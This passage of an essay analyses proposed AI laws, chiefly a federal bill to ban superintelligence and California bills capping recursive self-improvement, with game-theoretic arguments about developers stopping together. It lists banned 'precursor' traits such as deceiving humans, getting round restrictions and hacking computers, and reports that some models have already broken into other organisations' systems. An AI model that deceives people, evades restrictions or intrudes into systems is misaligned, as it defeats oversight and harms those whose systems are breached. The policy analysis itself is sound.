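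### Other states and Congress

New York and Illinois used SB 53 as a blueprint for their own laws, so the weaknesses of enforcing company-written standards may extend beyond California. Congress could cut short the move to state-written standards. A bipartisan draft of the Great American AI Act, which had not been formally introduced when Newsweek reported on it in December 2026, would override for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Federal law prevails when the two conflict, and SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. Preemption would remove a state standard's legal force, however good the reasons for adopting the standard. Whether Congress was right to preempt state standards would depend partly on whether it replaced them with anything as protective.

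## Proposals to ban superintelligence or cap self-improving AI

California's planned standards would let developers keep building stronger models under supervision, but some legislators want the law to stop them at a certain point. Their bills seem to fit the mirroring requirement better than any other AI law does, because they reflect the plain moral norm that nobody may expose everyone else to catastrophe without their consent.

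### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a federal bill on 23 September 2026 that would permanently ban building or deploying artificial superintelligence. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill defines superintelligence as either any system that outperforms people at most kinds of mental work or any system that could devise and execute a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

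The bill would also ban less advanced systems that have a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to the libertarian magazine Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill lists six such characteristics and would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. They include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also mentions the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

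Work on models trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, the European threshold, would pause immediately, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and its approval before releasing a model. The department would also work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence.

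In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass Congress. It has not passed, and it will lapse if it does not pass before the next Congress begins on 3 January 2027. Casar now wants a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable AI systems with little or no human input.

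The second definition of superintelligence is close to the moral norm, because a machine able to destroy humanity exposes everyone to catastrophe. The first is a proxy, since a system could outperform people at most tasks and still be under firm control. Neither definition includes a condition about consent, so the ban would apply even if everyone on Earth agreed to take the risk. This matters little in practice, since 8.3 billion people will never all agree to it.

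### Caps on self-improvement in California

In November, California's agencies recommended a cap on recursive self-improvement, which the state's Governor describes as a model designing its own successor "without human input". Under that wording, a developer might escape a cap by having one engineer approve each design.

Two bills introduced on 7 December go further. Mowshowitz describes Senate Bill 11 as an outright moratorium. Senate Bill 27, by Senator Josh Becker, would slow development. Neither is law, and like AB 1, both must wait until January.

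Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the second bill and advised one of its sponsors, describe it in *Analyzing SB 27*. The bill covers developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ operations. From 1 April 2027, it would limit the share of a developer's computing that could go into frontier research. For a set period after the last change to a model, the developer could not use it to automate frontier research, but could still train it further, test it, serve it to customers or use it for safety and security. Newsweek reports that the state's Office of Emergency Services could set these limits and require a minimum share of computing for reducing risk. Developers would have to publish monthly reports on their use of computing, subject to independent verification.

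A cap on the share of computing used for research lets a company do more research as its total computing grows. Under a 50 per cent cap, a company with a million chips may use 500,000 for research, and if it buys another million to serve customers, it may use a million for research. A laboratory with a million chips and no customers may still use only 500,000 for research. The delay is easier to defend, since it gives testers time to find a model's faults before developers use it to help design the next one.

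Limits on the share of a company's chips that do research specify a vaguer duty to understand one model before relying on it to build a stronger one, though no moral norm concerns the share itself. How strict the limits should be depends on how soon recursive self-improvement might begin. Mowshowitz says he would not have endorsed such a bill a year ago, because he feared the state would implement it badly or too aggressively. He endorses it now because he thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away.

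### Precursor traits in existing models

Reason objects that the federal bill would ban AI that companies already use. When they announced the bill, the sponsors said today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list of precursor traits, so the sponsors' description implies that the leading developers could not lawfully possess their current models.

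Evidence about AI's role in research supports this reading. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a briefing from the research organisation GovAI, cites Anthropic's report that by August 2026 AI was completing 26 per cent of the company's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. In November, the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's role in the research.

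Whether this counts as "greatly" accelerating research is a matter of degree. Suppose AI does a fraction f of the work in no time, and the rest takes as long as before. Then:

> speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f)

Research goes about 1.35 times as fast when f is 26 per cent, twice as fast at 50 per cent, and 20 times as fast at 95 per cent. The bill sets no threshold for f or for the speedup. Reason adds that the word "automate" has no qualifier, so even a modest amount of automation might be enough.

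Supporters could answer that courts should read the list in light of the general definition. A poker program deceives humans whenever it bluffs, but bluffing at poker could not lead to superintelligence. That reading would protect the makers of poker programs but not frontier developers, who already use their models to help develop the next ones.

A bolder answer is that the bill should cover those models. Some have already broken into other organisations' computers, and a ban that applied only to finished superintelligence might come too late to enforce. The state therefore has to ban systems at an earlier stage, even if that includes some safe ones, just as the ban on the cheap drug process included some safe cases.

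This is a good reason to list precursors, but the list fits badly with the rest of the bill. If every frontier model has a forbidden trait, the new department will have little advanced AI left to charter. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. But a general-purpose model that can analyse medical data can often write code for AI research too.

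The vague wording also matters more because the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. An age of consent is over-inclusive, but everyone can tell how to obey it. An engineer cannot easily tell whether her model accelerates research "greatly", and she could go to prison for unreasonably risking a violation. The sponsors could fix this by replacing "greatly" with a measurable limit, but they would then have to defend the number they chose, as British regulators did.

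### Two developers who would stop together

Even with a clearer list of traits, the moral norm itself would have a problem. Suppose developers A and B are both close to building superintelligence. The chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone is 10 per cent whether one or both of them build it. Each developer earns $20 billion if both continue, $30 billion if it alone continues, and nothing if it stops. Each values its own loss from the catastrophe at $1 trillion, so a 10 per cent chance of it is an expected loss of $100 billion for each. The table gives their payoffs in billions of dollars and, for now, leaves out benefits to other people.

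| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | A: 0, B: 0. No danger | A: −100, B: −70. Danger 10 per cent |
| **A continues** | A: −70, B: −100. Danger 10 per cent | A: −80, B: −80. Danger 10 per cent |

A does better to stop if B stops, but if B continues, A loses $20 billion by stopping and nobody is any safer. Both prefer stopping together to every other outcome, but neither can achieve that alone. On these figures, A does better to stop if it believes the chance that B will stop is more than 22 per cent.

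Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were also pausing. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in February that he favoured trying to slow down if other countries did too.

Neither A nor B probably has a duty to stop alone. Either would give up $20 billion without making anyone safer, like the household that pays its share of the doctor's salary while the other nine refuse. But a law that made both stop would prevent 830 million expected deaths at a cost of $40 billion in profits. Such a law would be justified even though neither developer previously had a duty to stop.

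Once the law is in force and A can rely on B to obey it, A would create the whole danger by itself if it continued, so it has a duty to stop. The law creates this duty by assuring each developer that the other will comply. The strict version of the mirroring requirement therefore fails, because the duty did not hold before the law.

A defender of that version might reply that each developer already had a conditional duty to stop if the other stopped. This resembles a driver's duty to keep to whichever side of the road other drivers use. But drivers are safe when they all fulfil their duty, whereas both developers can fulfil theirs by continuing, since neither has to stop until the other does, and everyone remains in danger.

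The developers must therefore also owe the public a more active duty to support a joint stop. Each should offer to stop if the other does, accept inspections, and not lobby against a fair law that binds both. This duty holds whatever the other developer does and requires little sacrifice.

A prior duty satisfies the grounding version only if the case for the law would fail without it. One could argue that preventing 830 million expected deaths is reason enough for a law, even if nobody had a prior duty. That seems right if the government pays both developers to stop, but it is less convincing if the government threatens them with prison, because the benefit to other people does not by itself explain why the government may force these companies to bear the burden.

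The duty to support a joint stop helps explain the ban, since the law makes each developer do its part in an arrangement that it already had a duty to everyone to help set up. That duty also gives content to people's right not to be exposed to catastrophe. On Buchanan's account, a right exists only if someone owes the corresponding duty, and if neither developer has to stop alone, it is hard to say what else either of them owes. A ban backed by criminal penalties can therefore meet the grounding version of the requirement, but the prior norm is a duty to cooperate rather than a duty to stop.

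### The view that each must stop regardless

Many people would reject the claim that A may continue as long as B does. Someone paid to poison a reservoir cannot defend himself by saying that another man would have taken the money if he hadn't. The duty not to endanger others concerns a person's own actions, so it still applies when the victims would have been in the same danger anyway. On this view, A and B each wrong everyone by continuing, and a ban would come close to satisfying even the strict version.

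The comparison is persuasive for a developer that continues only for the money. But some developers say they continue because a careful company at the frontier makes the world safer than a careless one would. Two rival developers may each believe they are the more careful one, but at most one of them can be right.

The table assumed that the chance of catastrophe would stay the same if A alone stopped, and the argument depends heavily on that assumption. If A's withdrawal lowered the chance from 10 per cent to 9.9, perhaps because B would feel less rushed, it would prevent 8.3 million expected deaths at a cost to A of about $2,400 each, and A would clearly have a duty to stop. If A's withdrawal raised the chance to 10.1 per cent instead, then by the same calculation A should carry on. Nobody can measure effects this small, and A has a financial motive to believe that withdrawing would raise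 the risk.

Some employees of AI companies support a joint stop while their employers continue. Cappelletti quotes two who endorsed the federal bill: Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself. Endorsing the bill would partly fulfil a prior duty to support a joint stop, but not a prior duty to refuse to take part whatever others do.

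The law can be justified whether it enforces an existing duty to stop or creates a new one. The difference affects how to judge developers before the law passes. If each developer already has a duty to stop, those who continue are doing wrong today, and a later conviction would condemn conduct that was wrong before the statute. If they only have a duty to cooperate, a company that presses for a binding rule while continuing its research may be meeting that duty.

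### Disagreement about the size of the risk

The two developers agreed that the chance of catastrophe was 10 per cent, but actual developers, scientists and legislators do not agree on a figure. Scholz thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path. Cerón Uribe expects superintelligence to go either extremely right or extremely wrong. Others think these fears are ridiculous.

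What the law has to do depends on the developers' estimate of the risk. In the example, if both put it above 3 per cent, assurance that the other will stop is enough, because each then wants to stop too. Between 2 and 3 per cent, both would rather stop together than continue together, but each would gain by continuing after the other had stopped, so the law needs penalties as well as assurance. Below 2 per cent, both prefer to continue. A 1 per cent risk would still mean 83 million expected deaths, nearly all of them among people with no share in the profits. Developers' willingness to run a risk is therefore poor evidence that the law should allow it. Casar similarly said that relying on companies' own risk tolerance "is not how this works in any other industry".

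Better risk calculations are unlikely to settle the disagreement soon. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on how best to model AI risks. Nuclear engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail and estimate how likely each is, but nobody can draw up such a list for general-purpose AI because it works in open-ended settings. Experts dispute the structure of the risk scenarios as well as the numerical estimates.

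A legislature could follow the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which Jackson and colleagues cite as examples of treating some risks as intolerable without weighing them case by case. The precedent is imperfect because the harms of those weapons were already known, and nobody expected the weapons to help cure diseases, as some people expect of superintelligence.

A law is safer if it rests on a premise that people with different risk estimates can all accept. Someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent and someone who puts it at 50 can agree that no developer has yet shown superintelligence to be safe, and that whoever wants to build it owes the people at risk reasonable assurance. Sanders relied on a version of this argument when he told reporters that if industry leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them build more advanced products.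 The argument supports a pause and a requirement of approval, but not a permanent ban, since a developer might one day provide the assurance.

Reversibility also matters when the facts are uncertain. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises a paper by the research organisation RAND, which argues that the United States should preserve its freedom to act because nobody knows how the next phase of AI will unfold. A government can lift a pause or raise a cap if the danger proves smaller than it feared, but it cannot undo a catastrophe. This strategy gives only limited support to a ban, however, because RAND also aims to secure American geopolitical advantage, which a long pause could forfeit.

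### The best argument against a ban

Opponents can accept that superintelligence would be as powerful as the sponsors fear and argue that a ban would therefore sacrifice greater benefits. ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, called banning advances in AI a profound mistake because more capable systems could speed up medicine and science and lower the cost of living. Suppose superintelligence would halve the world's 60 million deaths a year. A permanent ban would then fail to prevent 30 million deaths a year, or 3 billion over a century. If only deaths count and the population stays at today's size, the ban would be worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe were above about 36 per cent.

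A ten-year pause would forgo saving 300 million lives. It would be worthwhile if research during the pause lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than about 3.6 percentage points. If nobody learned anything during the pause, it would only postpone the danger.

Supporters can reply that the calculation leaves out all the later generations that extinction would prevent from existing. They can also argue that less powerful AI might deliver many of the same cures. But that argument works only if the law allows useful models, and a broad reading of the precursor traits would ban them.

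Developers abroad make the critics' argument stronger still. If B is in a country that does not adopt the ban, an American law makes A stop alone. The danger stays at 10 per cent, the benefits go to whoever controls B, and the assurance that justified the law is missing. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary and wants an AI agency, but opposes a ban that is both permanent and unilateral. SB 27 has the same weakness at the state level, since California can reach fewer developers than Congress can.

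A unilateral American pause might still give governments time to negotiate. President Trump says that the United States leads China "by a lot". If he is right, a pause would delay the first superintelligence by roughly the length of that lead. The argument is weaker if the lead is only a few months, or if foreign developers depend on American advances that they would soon copy.

Congress could instead make its ban conditional on China adopting a matching one. Such a law would be almost the same as each developer's duty to stop if the other stops, and it would have the same defect, because both countries could comply while continuing to build. The federal bill's instruction to seek international agreements avoids this defect, because the government would have to act on it before any other country had stopped.
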